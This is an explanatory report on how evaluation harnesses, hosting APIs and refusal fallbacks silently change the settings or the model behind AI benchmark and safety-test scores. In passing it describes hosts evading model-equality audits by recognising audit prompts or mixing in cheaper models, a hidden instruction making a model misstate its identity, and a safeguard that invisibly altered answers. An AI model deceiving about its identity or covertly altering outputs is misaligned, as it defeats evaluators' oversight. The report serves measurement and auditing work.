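Changing the number of generations per prompt doesn't change a model's average failure rate, but it does change the chance of a FAIL. With 100 prompts and a failure rate of 0.1%, that chance is 9.5% at one generation per prompt, 39% at five and 63% at ten. In the 2023 discussion, leondz listed the default number of generations among the settings that "if changed, will still give the same reported security". Today's core file puts "generations" in the "run" group, and NVIDIA's *config* describes a separate group, "system", for options that don't affect the security assessment.

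### Inspect's order of precedence

Inspect also ranks five sources of settings, though not the same five. According to UK AISI's *Task Configuration* (UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute), the order from lowest to highest is:

1. the task definition, which is the code that describes a test
2. changes made with task_with()
3. a file named .env
4. environment variables set in the shell
5. options on the command line, or arguments to the function eval()

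A setting in a .env file can override a value typed on the command line. Inspect tasks can have their own parameters, which users set with the -T option. One of UK AISI's examples is a task with a parameter called "temperature". Suppose an evaluator runs it with "-T temperature=1.0", and a .env file contains INSPECT_EVAL_TEMPERATURE=0.0. By the published order, the run uses 0.0, because -T only changes the task definition, which is the lowest layer. Typing "--temperature 1.0" would have worked, since that option belongs to the highest layer. UK AISI recommends against giving tasks parameters that duplicate Inspect's own options.

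Generation settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort, can also differ between models, because a run can involve several. Evaluators can set them for the whole evaluation, the task, a particular model or a single model call. Whether the setting for the whole evaluation or the one for a particular model takes precedence depends on what the model is used for.

For the models under test, an evaluation-wide setting overrides a setting attached to an individual model. UK AISI's *Using Models* gives an example command that runs one OpenAI model twice, once with low reasoning effort and once with high, by attaching a setting to each copy. If the evaluator adds "--reasoning-effort medium", both copies run at medium. The results would then appear to show that reasoning effort makes no difference.

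For graders and other helper models, the model's own setting can override the evaluation-wide one. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes an option called fail_on_refusal, which stops a test item with an error when a model's safety filter declines a request. Without it, Inspect normally scores the refusal like any other answer, typically as zero. An evaluation-wide fail_on_refusal also applies to the grader, which may refuse to read the harmful text it is supposed to judge in a safety test. If the grader has its own value for the option, that value takes precedence, so evaluators can stop an item when the target model refuses but not when the grader does. UK AISI documents this behaviour for fail_on_refusal in particular, so for temperature it is safer to set the grader's value explicitly.

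The same option shows why an on/off switch needs three states: on, off and unset. If a task turns fail_on_refusal on and the evaluator's command doesn't mention it, the option stays on. Only a separate flag, --no-fail-on-refusal, turns it off. Inspect therefore needs a default value for "unset" that nobody could type as a real setting. UK AISI's *inspect eval*, the reference page for the command, lists this value as Sentinel.UNSET. If the default were "false" at the highest layer, every command without the flag would override the task and turn the option off.

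### Other ways to get the wrong value

Even with a sound rule for empty values, an option can have no effect because the program never reads it, for example when its name is misspelled or in the wrong place. If evaluators set a temperature under garak's "openai" module and later switch to a different type of generator, the file still contains a valid temperature, but it no longer applies to the model they are testing. NVIDIA's configuration guide doesn't explain how garak handles unrecognised names.

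lm-evaluation-harness, which the research group EleutherAI develops, had a bug of this kind even when users spelled everything correctly. EleutherAI's *Pull requests*, the project's list of proposed code changes, includes a fix from May 2024 for temperatures that users passed through the option --gen_kwargs. When the harness ran a model with vLLM, a popular inference engine, it didn't respect them. Other options do nothing by design. Inspect's stream_idle_timeout, which abandons a stalled response, works with some providers and is "silently inert" on the rest, as UK AISI warns.

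The file format can also change a value before any layer takes effect. Many tests tell the model to stop at the end of a line, written in code as \n. YAML converts \n to a line break only inside double quotes. EleutherAI's *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* warns that a harness given '\n' will look for a backslash followed by the letter n. Hardly any answer contains that, so the model would keep writing past the intended stopping point, and the extra text could affect the grade.

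When a setting is a list or a group, a higher layer can either replace the lower layer's values or add to them. Inspect does both, depending on the option and the layer. It replaces a task's tags or metadata with those an evaluator supplies through task_with(), but merges them with those supplied on the command line. A wrong tag matters little unless someone uses tags to decide which runs to include in a report.

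Inspect's solvers carry more risk. A solver is the series of steps that produces an answer, such as a prompt to reason step by step followed by a call to the model. A new solver replaces the old one entirely, so an evaluator who supplies only the step they want to add loses the others. The function task_with() can cause a similar error because it changes the original task instead of making a copy. In UK AISI's example, someone loads a task once and adapts it twice, first for agent A and then for agent B, and both versions end up with agent B. Any difference between the two scores would then be random variation, but the report would present it as a difference between two agents.

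Forgotten files are harder to notice, because nothing in the command refers to them. garak reads its site file on every run. Inspect looks for a .env file in the current folder and, if there isn't one, in the folders above it. According to UK AISI's *Options*, every command-line option has an equivalent environment variable, so a line such as INSPECT_EVAL_LIMIT=50 in a parent folder would cap every test run below it at 50 items. But if a colleague creates a new .env file in the project folder to hold an API key, Inspect finds that one first and ignores the settings in the parent folder's file. UK AISI tells users never to put .env files under version control, since they usually contain secret keys. Following this sensible advice means that someone who downloads the project's code to check a result won't get the file that may have determined the settings behind that result.

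Two files whose names differ only in their extension can cause the same confusion. garak accepts "--config latent1" for a file called latent1.json, but requires the full name for latent1.yaml. An evaluator who has edited the YAML version and types the short name would load the old JSON version, if it still exists.

Tools also rank the same layers differently. Prime Intellect, a company that develops open models, ranks configuration files above environment variables in its training software, though its documentation also says users can set environment variables "to override the config values". In Inspect WandB, an add-on that sends Inspect's results to an online dashboard, environment variables rank above settings files. Someone who works with both could easily expect the wrong layer to take precedence.

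Finally, an upgrade can change settings that nobody has touched. NVIDIA warns users not to edit garak's core file because package updates will overwrite it. leondz planned this from the start, and wanted to hide the file in a subfolder with a notice that it would "get clobbered". But the enable_experimental option can be set only by editing that file. Users who leave the file alone are also affected, because they get the new version's defaults. A team that relied on the old default of 10 generations would now get 5 from the same command.

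The names of settings change as well as their values. The current core file calls the model under test "target_name", while the sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Update and Delete Aditor Configuration*, a guide to its hosted version of garak, still uses "model_name". Garak accepts both names on the command line. NVIDIA's *CLI reference for garak* lists a --fix option that updates old configuration files, but users have to run it themselves.

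Defaults in a harness's code can matter even more than those in its files. EleutherAI's *Releases* describes an update to the prompts and answer-reading rules of several benchmarks in lm-evaluation-harness. With the update, the model Orca 2's score on one set of reasoning problems rose from 0% to 42%.

### A worked example

Several of these errors can occur in a single run. In this invented example, a harness has the same five layers as garak, but it also has two flaws. Its generator plugin contains the line "temperature = temperature or 1.0", and the harness ignores setting names it doesn't recognise. The evaluators write a run file for a scan of model A. They want temperature 0, ten generations per prompt and the standard cap of 256 prompts per probe. But they misspell "generations" as "generation", and they have forgotten that somebody set the cap to 50 in the site file during a trial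 last month.

| Option | Plugin code | Core file | Site file | Run file | Command line | Requested | Resolved | Deciding layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | – | blank | – | model A | – | model A | model A | run file |
| Temperature | 1.0 | – | – | 0 | – | 0 | **1.0** | plugin code |
| Generations per prompt | 1 | 5 | – | 10 (misspelled) | – | 10 | **5** | core file |
| Prompts per probe | – | 256 | 50 | – | – | 256 | **50** | site file |
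| Threshold for a failure | – | 0.5 | – | – | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | core file |
| Random seed | – | blank | – | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | command line |

Three of the six options are wrong, each from a different cause, but the harness raises no error because 1.0, 5 and 50 are all legal values. A colleague who reviews the run file will see a temperature of 0, will probably read "generation: 10" as correct, and won't see the cap because it isn't in that file.

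For a probe with at least 256 prompts, the evaluators expect 2,560 answers and get 250. If model A fails on 0.1% of attempts, the full scan would have had a 92% chance of finding at least one failure, but the scan that ran had a 22% chance. These figures leave out any effect of temperature, which could raise or lower the failure rate. Most likely, the scan finds no failures and the evaluators report it as a run with ten generations per prompt at temperature 0.

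Printing the combined settings before the run would reveal two of the errors. garak's --list_config option does this, showing the active configuration without starting a scan. In the invented harness, the printout would show 5 generations and a cap of 50. It would still show a temperature of 0, because the plugin replaces that value later, when it loads.

### Why tools have defaults and layers

Layered settings let evaluators rely on defaults for options they know little about. garak's core file alone has more than 30 options, and most people who run a scan have no informed opinion about, for example, the maximum number of parallel workers. Making evaluators state every setting in one file would eliminate forgotten site files and surprising precedence, but many would copy somebody else's file, as the Hadoop user with the duplicated configuration did.

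Layers also let people change one setting without editing the test. In UK AISI's shared collection of tests, inspect_evals, the *Configurability Standard for inspect_evals tasks* asks test authors to expose only the options essential to a particular test. Users control the model, the sampling settings and the limits from the outer layers. Without those layers, a team that wanted a different temperature would have to edit its own copy of the code, and different teams' copies would soon differ in ways nobody had recorded. A settings file is easier to share and compare than an edited program. EleutherAI's *Configuration Files* recommends such files for settings people want to reuse, and UK AISI suggests using one to record the generation parameters from a published paper.

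Defaults also help with comparison, because two teams that accept a harness's defaults will agree on dozens of settings that neither would have thought to mention. This benefit lasts only as long as the defaults stay the same. Two teams can both truthfully report that they ran garak with its default number of generations, even though one sent each prompt ten times and the other five. On balance, layers are still worth keeping, particularly since the worst errors in this section are easy to fix. A programmer can replace "or" with an explicit test for null in one line, and a harness can stop with an error when it reads an unrecognized name.

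## Which model answers the test

In the worked example, three settings were wrong, but the harness had the right name for the target model. Another model might still have answered, because the harness only sends that name to a host, and the host determines which weights receive the prompt.

| How the answering model changes | Who controls it | What the evaluators' settings show |
|---|---|---|
| The harness fills in a blank name | the harness | a blank |
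| An alias moves to a new version | the developer or host | the same name as before |
| A host alters the weights | the host | the right name |
| A router picks a different model | the gateway or host | the right name |
| A fallback model answers after a refusal | the evaluators and the developer | the right name, and perhaps a fallback option |

### Blank names, aliases and redirects

If evaluators leave the target name blank, garak fills in its default model. This is the easiest case to catch because the substitution happens on the evaluators' own machine, where they can print the resolved name.

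An alias is a short name that a provider points at one version of a model. For example, "gpt-5" can stand for "gpt-5-2025-08-07". If the provider points the alias at another version between two runs, the same command tests two different models. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using the fixed version names that providers usually also offer.

A host can redirect even a fixed model name to a different model. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Together AI announced the redirect in its public changelog, but a team that missed the announcement and reran an old script would have got a score for the wrong model.

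In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected the switch by querying the APIs. They looked for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first tokens. At temperature 0, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other, and even a small change to the weights tends to break the tie. The researchers sampled up to five of these prompts 50 times for each endpoint (one model at one host), then three times a day for 23 days. Eight of the 53 endpoints changed and did not change back. Together AI's changelog directly confirms only one of these eight changes.

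An earlier study covered more endpoints for longer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model assigned to its most likely next tokens and flagged an endpoint when the averages suddenly shifted. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of them affected models with downloadable weights. At the average rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, a month-long evaluation would have about a 7% chance of spanning one. Rates by host ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero across 19 OpenAI endpoints.

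These changes are only suspected, because the method can't tell new weights from new software or hardware. When the researchers asked the hosts, Nebius AI and Lambda wouldn't give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. Ordinary monitoring wouldn't help evaluators notice such changes. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of measurement failures, estimates that unannounced changes take from a day to several weeks to detect, because they don't raise the error rate.

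### Altered weights and routers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can host the model, and a host can save money by quantizing it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. The effect on test scores can be small. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared original models with versions quantized to 8 bits. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test, and its quantized copy scored 77.8%. But the smaller Llama-3-8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a set of mathematics problems when quantized. Hosts may also fine-tune a model or add a watermark to its text.

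Routers add another uncertainty. OpenRouter connects users to more than 60 hosts, so two runs under one model name can go to differently altered copies. A host can also route requests internally, for example by sending them to a less busy variant of the model when demand is high. This may be accidental. As Chauvin and colleagues recount, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. (A host can also run the right weights with the wrong settings, which the next section covers.)

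### Fallback after a refusal

Anthropic's Claude 5 models have safety classifiers, which screen requests for hazardous content and can decline them. Evaluators can ask for another model to answer when this happens. With Inspect, a run that tests Claude Fable 5 and names Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback model works like this:

1. Inspect sends the prompt to Fable 5, along with the name of the fallback model.
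2. A classifier declines the request, either before Fable 5 has written anything or partway through its answer.
3. Anthropic's server runs the same request on Opus 4.8, without a new call from Inspect.
4. Inspect receives one normal response, which names Opus 4.8 as the model that produced it.
5. For about an hour, Anthropic may send later turns of that conversation straight to Opus 4.8.

The last step is called sticky routing, and it matters most for agents. If a classifier declines the third message of a 30-message task, Opus 4.8 may answer most of the messages. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes sticky routing as "best-effort", so later messages may also go back to Fable 5 at any time. Anthropic recognises a conversation by a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its opening content. If an evaluator sends the same prompt ten times within an hour, one refusal might therefore send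 some of the repeats to Opus 4.8 as well.

A single answer can come from two models. If Inspect or another client streams the answer and a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through, the fallback model continues from what Fable 5 had written. Without streaming, Anthropic discards the partial answer and the fallback model writes a new one from the beginning.

According to UK AISI, Inspect ignores this option with a warning when the model runs on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex or Microsoft's Azure, or when the evaluators send their requests as a batch. Two teams could run the same command through different platforms, and one would get Opus 4.8's answers where the other got refusals. If the team that got refusals doesn't read the warning, it has made a silent configuration error.

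Heavy traffic can also change the balance between refusals and fallback answers from one run to the next, because Anthropic returns the original refusal when the fallback model is overloaded. Evaluators who call the API directly can also set the fallback to "default", which lets Anthropic choose a model according to the type of hazard. They then don't know in advance which model will answer, or whether any will, because some types of hazard have no recommended fallback.

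Inspect keeps a fairly good record of fallbacks. For each answer, it logs the model requested, the model that served the answer and the number of requests that fell back. It also marks where the handoff happened in the transcript and totals the fallbacks for each test item. That total includes fallbacks by helper models such as graders, so a nonzero count doesn't prove that the target model was replaced. To check, evaluators need to compare the names of the requested and serving models stored with the count.

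UK AISI writes that the API does not report why the classifier declined a request that a fallback model then served, but Anthropic's current documentation shows a field that gives the reason, such as "cyber" or "bio". UK AISI also lists only Opus 4.8 as a permitted fallback for Fable 5, while Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 5 too. These rules are evidently changing quickly, so a report that says only "with fallback enabled" may soon be impossible to interpret.

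Other software makes the handoff harder to see. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Code records the handoff in a separate log event, not in the answer. Evaluators had to search the logs to find out which tasks Opus 4.8 had answered. According to WinBuzzer (2026), Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with a safeguard that invisibly altered answers when Anthropic suspected that someone was collecting them to train a rival model. Researchers objected that this could distort evaluations, and Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden changes with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

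### What a mixed score measures

Suppose a classifier declines a fraction *f* of the questions meant for model A, and model B answers those instead. If the declined questions are about as hard as the rest,

measured score = (1 − *f*) × A's score + *f* × B's score

Without a fallback, the refused tasks normally score zero and the second term disappears. If A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.5, the results are:

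| Share of questions declined | With fallback | Refusals scored as zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

A is the same model in every row. Its score fell from 0.71 to 0.62 only because the classifier changed, but someone who saw the drop might conclude that A had got worse.

This may have happened to Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 and later re-released with an additional cybersecurity classifier. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, Mercor measured 54.8% for the re-released model, roughly 10 points below its June score. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%. If fallback explained the whole drop and the blocked tasks were of average difficulty, the new classifier would have sent about half the tasks to Opus 4.8. This estimate is rough, but Mercor also attributes the drop to the classifier.

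Declined questions are rarely a random sample, though. A more accurate version of the formula uses A's score on the questions it answered and B's score on the ones it took over. This gives the exact measured score, but not how A would have done on the questions it declined. If A scores 0.8 on the 70% it answers, its score on the full test could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.86.

Vals AI, which runs independent benchmarks, explains in *Claude Fable 5* that it enabled the fallback because the API refused a high share of questions, especially about biology and cybersecurity. The company published scores under both rules, and did the same for the next version in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

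| Model and test | Fallback answers included | Counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 85.02% | 79.03% |

The two GPQA scores show roughly how much of the test each model answered. Opus 4.8 correctly answered 37.6% of the questions, which is the gap between the two scores. It answered at most 44.4% in total, because Fable 5 answered 55.56% correctly itself. About two-fifths of the 93.18% published for Fable 5 therefore came from Opus 4.8. Under the other rule, Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

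On Terminal-Bench, 23 of 267 tasks involved a fallback. The percentages imply that 16 of those succeeded (70%), compared with 211 of the other 244 (86%). This could mean that the fallback models were weaker, that the declined tasks were harder, or both.

The arithmetic can also show that reported figures don't match. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those its safeguards diverted. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that about 15% of tasks were diverted. Yet the evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* doesn't explain the difference. The 35% may also include refused tasks that are missing from the diverted group.

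The overall Vals Index barely moved because few of its questions triggered the classifiers. Safety tests trigger them much more often because many of their prompts are hazardous by design. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A test made up of such questions would almost entirely measure Opus 4.8 if the fallback was on, and would give a score close to zero if it was off.

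The meaning of a zero score depends on the purpose of the test. If evaluators want to know whether the public can get dangerous help from Fable 5, they should count a refusal as a good result. If they want to know what the model could do for someone who got past the classifier, a refusal provides almost no evidence, and scoring it as zero makes the model look incapable. When Opus 4.8 answers as a fallback, the harness attributes its harmful answers or refusals to Fable 5, so the attack success rate can be too high or too low.

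*The Batch* argues that bypassing the classifiers wouldn't solve the problem, because the score would then be for a version of Fable 5 that the public can't use. This is a good reason to test the model with and without the classifiers, but not to publish one blended score. Evaluators can set Inspect to stop with an error on refusals, or at least report *f* next to the score.

### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

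Evaluators can easily count fallbacks that the API reports, but otherwise they have to infer the model from its answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a statistical test for doing this. An auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same probability distribution.

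The test scores the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same character. It then combines three averages:

distance = (similarity within the trusted answers) + (similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two sets)

Suppose the only possible answers are Y and N. The trusted copy gives each half the time, and the service gives Y 90% of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.5, and two from the service match with probability 0.82. One answer from each matches with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. If both gave Y equally often, the distance would be 0.

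With a limited number of answers, the distance will rarely be exactly 0, even for an honest service. The auditor therefore needs to know how large the distance gets by chance. One way to estimate this is to pool the answers, shuffle them into two new sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than almost all of the shuffled ones, the service fails the test.

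The main version of the test uses 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, with an average of 10 answers per prompt. In simulations, its median power to detect quantized and watermarked models was 77.4%, where power is the chance of flagging a model that is different. It almost always detected a swap between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of swaps between closely related ones, such as Llama-3.1 8B and 70B.

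Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven of them (35%) failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. The team did not share the research with any of the hosts before publication.

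A failure shows that the answers differ, but not whether the cause is different weights, wrong sampling settings or faulty software. Another method, fingerprinting, is meant to identify the model by comparing its answers to chosen questions with those of known models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used both methods on "shadow APIs", resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the requests go. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

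The team tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. Eleven (45.83%) failed fingerprinting, and three more matched the right model only loosely. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In four of the 11 cases, though, the fingerprint pointed to a stronger or newer model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which doesn't fit a host cutting costs.

The services also changed safety results. In one jailbreak test, Gemini-2.5-flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google's own API and about 0.67 through all three resellers, so a study that used any of the resellers would have made the model look safer than it was. In another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through OpenAI and 0.04 through one reseller.

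Fingerprinting identified all three Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints as the right model, two of them as close matches, but their accuracy on a medical exam was about 37%, compared with 83.8% through Google. Either the fingerprints were wrong or something other than the model's identity lowered the accuracy. When the researchers set up services with known models behind them, fingerprinting missed 5% of the substitutions and the equality test missed 18.67%.

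Mixing makes substitution much harder to detect. Cai and colleagues point out that a host can send only some requests to a cheaper model, so that the auditor sees

*P*<sub>mixed</sub> = *p* × *P*<sub>named</sub> + (1 − *p*) × *P*<sub>cheaper</sub>

where *p* is the share of requests that the named model answers. When 20% of the answers came from a quantized copy, the equality test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest host. A host could also recognise well-known audit prompts and use the real model only for those. Asking the model its name is no better, because a hidden instruction can tell it to give a different one.

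Honest hosts create the opposite problem because they use different settings and system prompts, which may shift every answer. Auditors who allow for this variation catch fewer substitutions. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tested audits of 200 requests in which a cheaper model answered 10%. Gao and colleagues' test had zero statistical power in these conditions. So did the method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which ranks each answer among many that the auditor generates locally and checks whether the ranks are evenly spread.

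The company's own method starts from the idea that a setting shifts all the answers, whereas partial substitution leaves a few odd ones. It measures how surprising each answer is to the named model:

*z* = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

It then finds the temperature at which the *z* values for the whole batch balance out around zero, which removes most of the effect of unknown settings. It counts the answers that still have a *z* above 3 and compares that count with the counts from honest configurations. The method caught the 10% substitution with a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of model and request type. It had no power in one of the other three, where an earlier release of the same model supplied the substituted answers. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints that the company judged honest.

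All of these methods need a trusted reference to compare with. For a Llama or Qwen model, that can be the published weights. For Claude or GPT, outsiders have only the developer's own API, so they can check a reseller against it or look for changes over time, but they can't verify the developer's claim about which model it runs. Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware that can prove which code and weights are running. In their test with one graphics processor, using this hardware reduced throughput by less than 3% under heavy load. This approach works only if the host agrees to offer it.

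An audit could also miss a substitution that affects only hazardous prompts. In Gao and colleagues' main test, models continue Wikipedia articles, which will seldom trigger a safety classifier, so an endpoint could pass and still send most of a biosecurity evaluation's prompts to another model. Zhang and colleagues found that all three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash passed the equality test on mathematics problems but failed it on both sets of harmful requests. Evaluators auditing a host for a safety test should therefore include prompts like those in the safety test.

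### Llama 4 Maverick

Sometimes a developer deliberately enters a different model from the one it releases. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The score put Maverick in second place, but Meta's announcement acknowledged that it came from an "experimental chat version", not the weights Meta released for download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version had been customised to appeal to human voters. When LMArena ranked the released version later that month, it came 32nd.

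Meta knew which model it had submitted, and the leaderboard tested that model correctly, so this wasn't a silent configuration error. But the effect was much the same for a developer who downloaded Maverick because of its rank, because the score came from a model they didn't have.

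## Sampling settings, reasoning effort and output limits

A host that runs the right weights can still run them with the wrong settings. The best known of these is temperature, *T*, which controls how strongly the draw favours the tokens with the highest raw scores. Written out in full, the rule is the softmax formula:

P(*i*) = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>/*T*)

Here *z*<sub>i</sub> is the raw score of token *i*, and the sum covers every possible token, so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model has just read a harmful request and has only three possible first tokens, "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well", with raw scores of 3, 1 and 0:

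| Temperature | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 makes "Sure" about six times as likely. A temperature of 0 would make the formula divide by zero, so engines instead take the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. A high temperature brings the odds closer together but doesn't make them equal, so UK AISI tells evaluators who need random assignment, such as a random order of answer options, to do it in their own code.

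Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches *p*, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. At temperature 1, a top-p of 0.9 keeps "Sorry" and "Sure", but a top-p of 0.8 keeps only "Sorry", so even at this temperature the model always starts with the same token. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens instead.

A seed is the starting value for the random draws. In principle, the same seed and settings give the same answer. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, Google picks a random seed by default, and changing another setting can change the answer even if the seed stays the same. The vLLM engine starts from a seed of 0 unless its operator chooses another, so the effect of leaving the seed blank depends on the system.

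Two more settings matter for models that reason before they answer. Reasoning effort controls roughly how much they reason, usually on a scale such as low, medium and high. The output limit is the largest number of tokens the model may produce.

### gpt-oss-120b on eleven hosts

In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the same mathematics exam, AIME 2025, on 11 hosts. It requested high reasoning effort from all of them and ran the exam 32 times on each. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, recorded the median scores and the updated results from 20 August:

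| Host | First score | 20 August | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita, Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | – |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% | none |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | improved, cause not given |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | none |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | ran at medium effort |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed | probably its compressed version of the model |
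| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% | none |

Azure's median run got 24 of the exam's 30 questions right, and the leading hosts' got 28. Lucas Pickup, an engineer at Microsoft, explained that Azure had been using an old version of vLLM that didn't apply the effort setting, "so all requests defaulted to medium". After Microsoft updated vLLM, Azure caught up with the leaders.

The setting was easy to lose because the engine writes gpt-oss's effort level into the system message instead of passing it as a numeric sampling parameter, and the level is optional in the code shown in vLLM's *harmony utils*. An engine that ignores the requested level can therefore still build a valid message and return a normal answer. Artificial Analysis noticed the error because it had ten other hosts to compare with. A team that tested the model only on Azure would have reported 80% at high effort. In a test of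 a dangerous capability, the same error would have made the model look less capable than it was.

Nobody had publicly explained the scores at Amazon, Google Vertex or Parasail by the time of the update. Parasail's median was only one question short, which may be chance. Amazon also fell short on other tests. ndurner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* cites gaps of 6.3 points on GPQA Diamond and 4.9% on IFBench, a test of following instructions, though Amazon's scores later rose. Epoch AI found that OpenRouter failed to pass the right effort level to Amazon, but that doesn't explain a low score on requests sent to Amazon directly. More generally, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* calls bugs and instabilities at API providers the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for new models.

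A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index that scores each host against the company's own copy of the official weights, which counts as 100%. Recent scores in its *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* are 104% for Amazon, 97% for Azure, 90% for Groq, 81% for Together AI and 78% for Google Vertex. The index uses different tests, so these figures don't continue the 2025 series. Still, the order has clearly changed. Amazon now matches the reference, and Together AI, one of the leaders in 2025, falls well short of it. A low score doesn't always indicate a bug. According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, Artificial Analysis uses the highest reasoning mode and the largest output limit that each host supports, and some hosts may support less than others.

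Evaluators can often check the effort level by counting reasoning tokens, since high effort should use more of them. This didn't work for one user of Google's hosted gpt-oss-120b, who got a response that contained reasoning text but had a reported count of zero (*Why are reasoning_tokens for openai/gpt-oss-120b-maas always returned as 0?*, a post on Google's developer forum).

### Settings that the harness drops or translates

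Sometimes the harness removes a setting because sending it would cause an error. GPT-5.5 and later OpenAI models reason by default, and while they do, OpenAI's API rejects temperature and top-p. According to UK AISI's *Reasoning*, the Inspect harness drops both settings with a warning. For most of these models, evaluators can turn reasoning off and then set a temperature, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they never accept one. Anthropic's models always reject these settings, and Inspect drops them with a warning there too. The statement "we tested all models at temperature 0" is therefore wrong for many of the strongest current models, even if the run file sets that temperature.

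Effort levels cause a different difficulty, because providers don't share a scale. Inspect accepts seven levels and translates each one into the nearest thing the provider offers:

| Model | "none" becomes | "medium" becomes | "max" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | an error | medium | max |
| Claude Fable 5 | reasoning stays on | medium | max |
| Gemini 3 Pro | reasoning stays on, with a warning | medium | high |
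| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | reasoning off | high | max |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | reasoning off | high | high |
| gpt-oss on Groq | the host's default | medium | high |

A comparison of these models "at medium effort" would run two of them at high effort. An experiment that turned reasoning off to test whether safety suffers would show no effect in Fable 5, because the model would still be reasoning. The provider can also change the setting after the harness has translated it. For example, DeepSeek's servers currently run V4-Pro at high effort when the request is for low.

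The output limit can also change the reasoning effort. Claude models from 3.7 to 4.5 take a number of reasoning tokens instead of an effort level, and Inspect sets this number to 10,000 for medium effort. OpenRouter uses its own formula for such models, which sets it to half the output limit at medium effort. An evaluator who lowers the output limit from 32,000 tokens to 4,096 to save money therefore also cuts the reasoning tokens from 16,000 to 2,048.

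Leaving the effort unset doesn't make a comparison fairer, because default levels differ between models. UK AISI's list of provider defaults includes minimal for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, low for Grok 4.3, medium for GPT-5.5 and max for Kimi K3. The default can also change between versions of one model, as it did from high in Claude Opus 5 to medium in Opus 5.5. If a team ran the same command on both and found the newer model worse at finding software vulnerabilities, for example, the different defaults might explain the result. For GPT-5.6 models, even a correctly received effort level sets only a maximum, and the models may not reason at all about a prompt they treat as easy.

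### Values inherited from the model's own files

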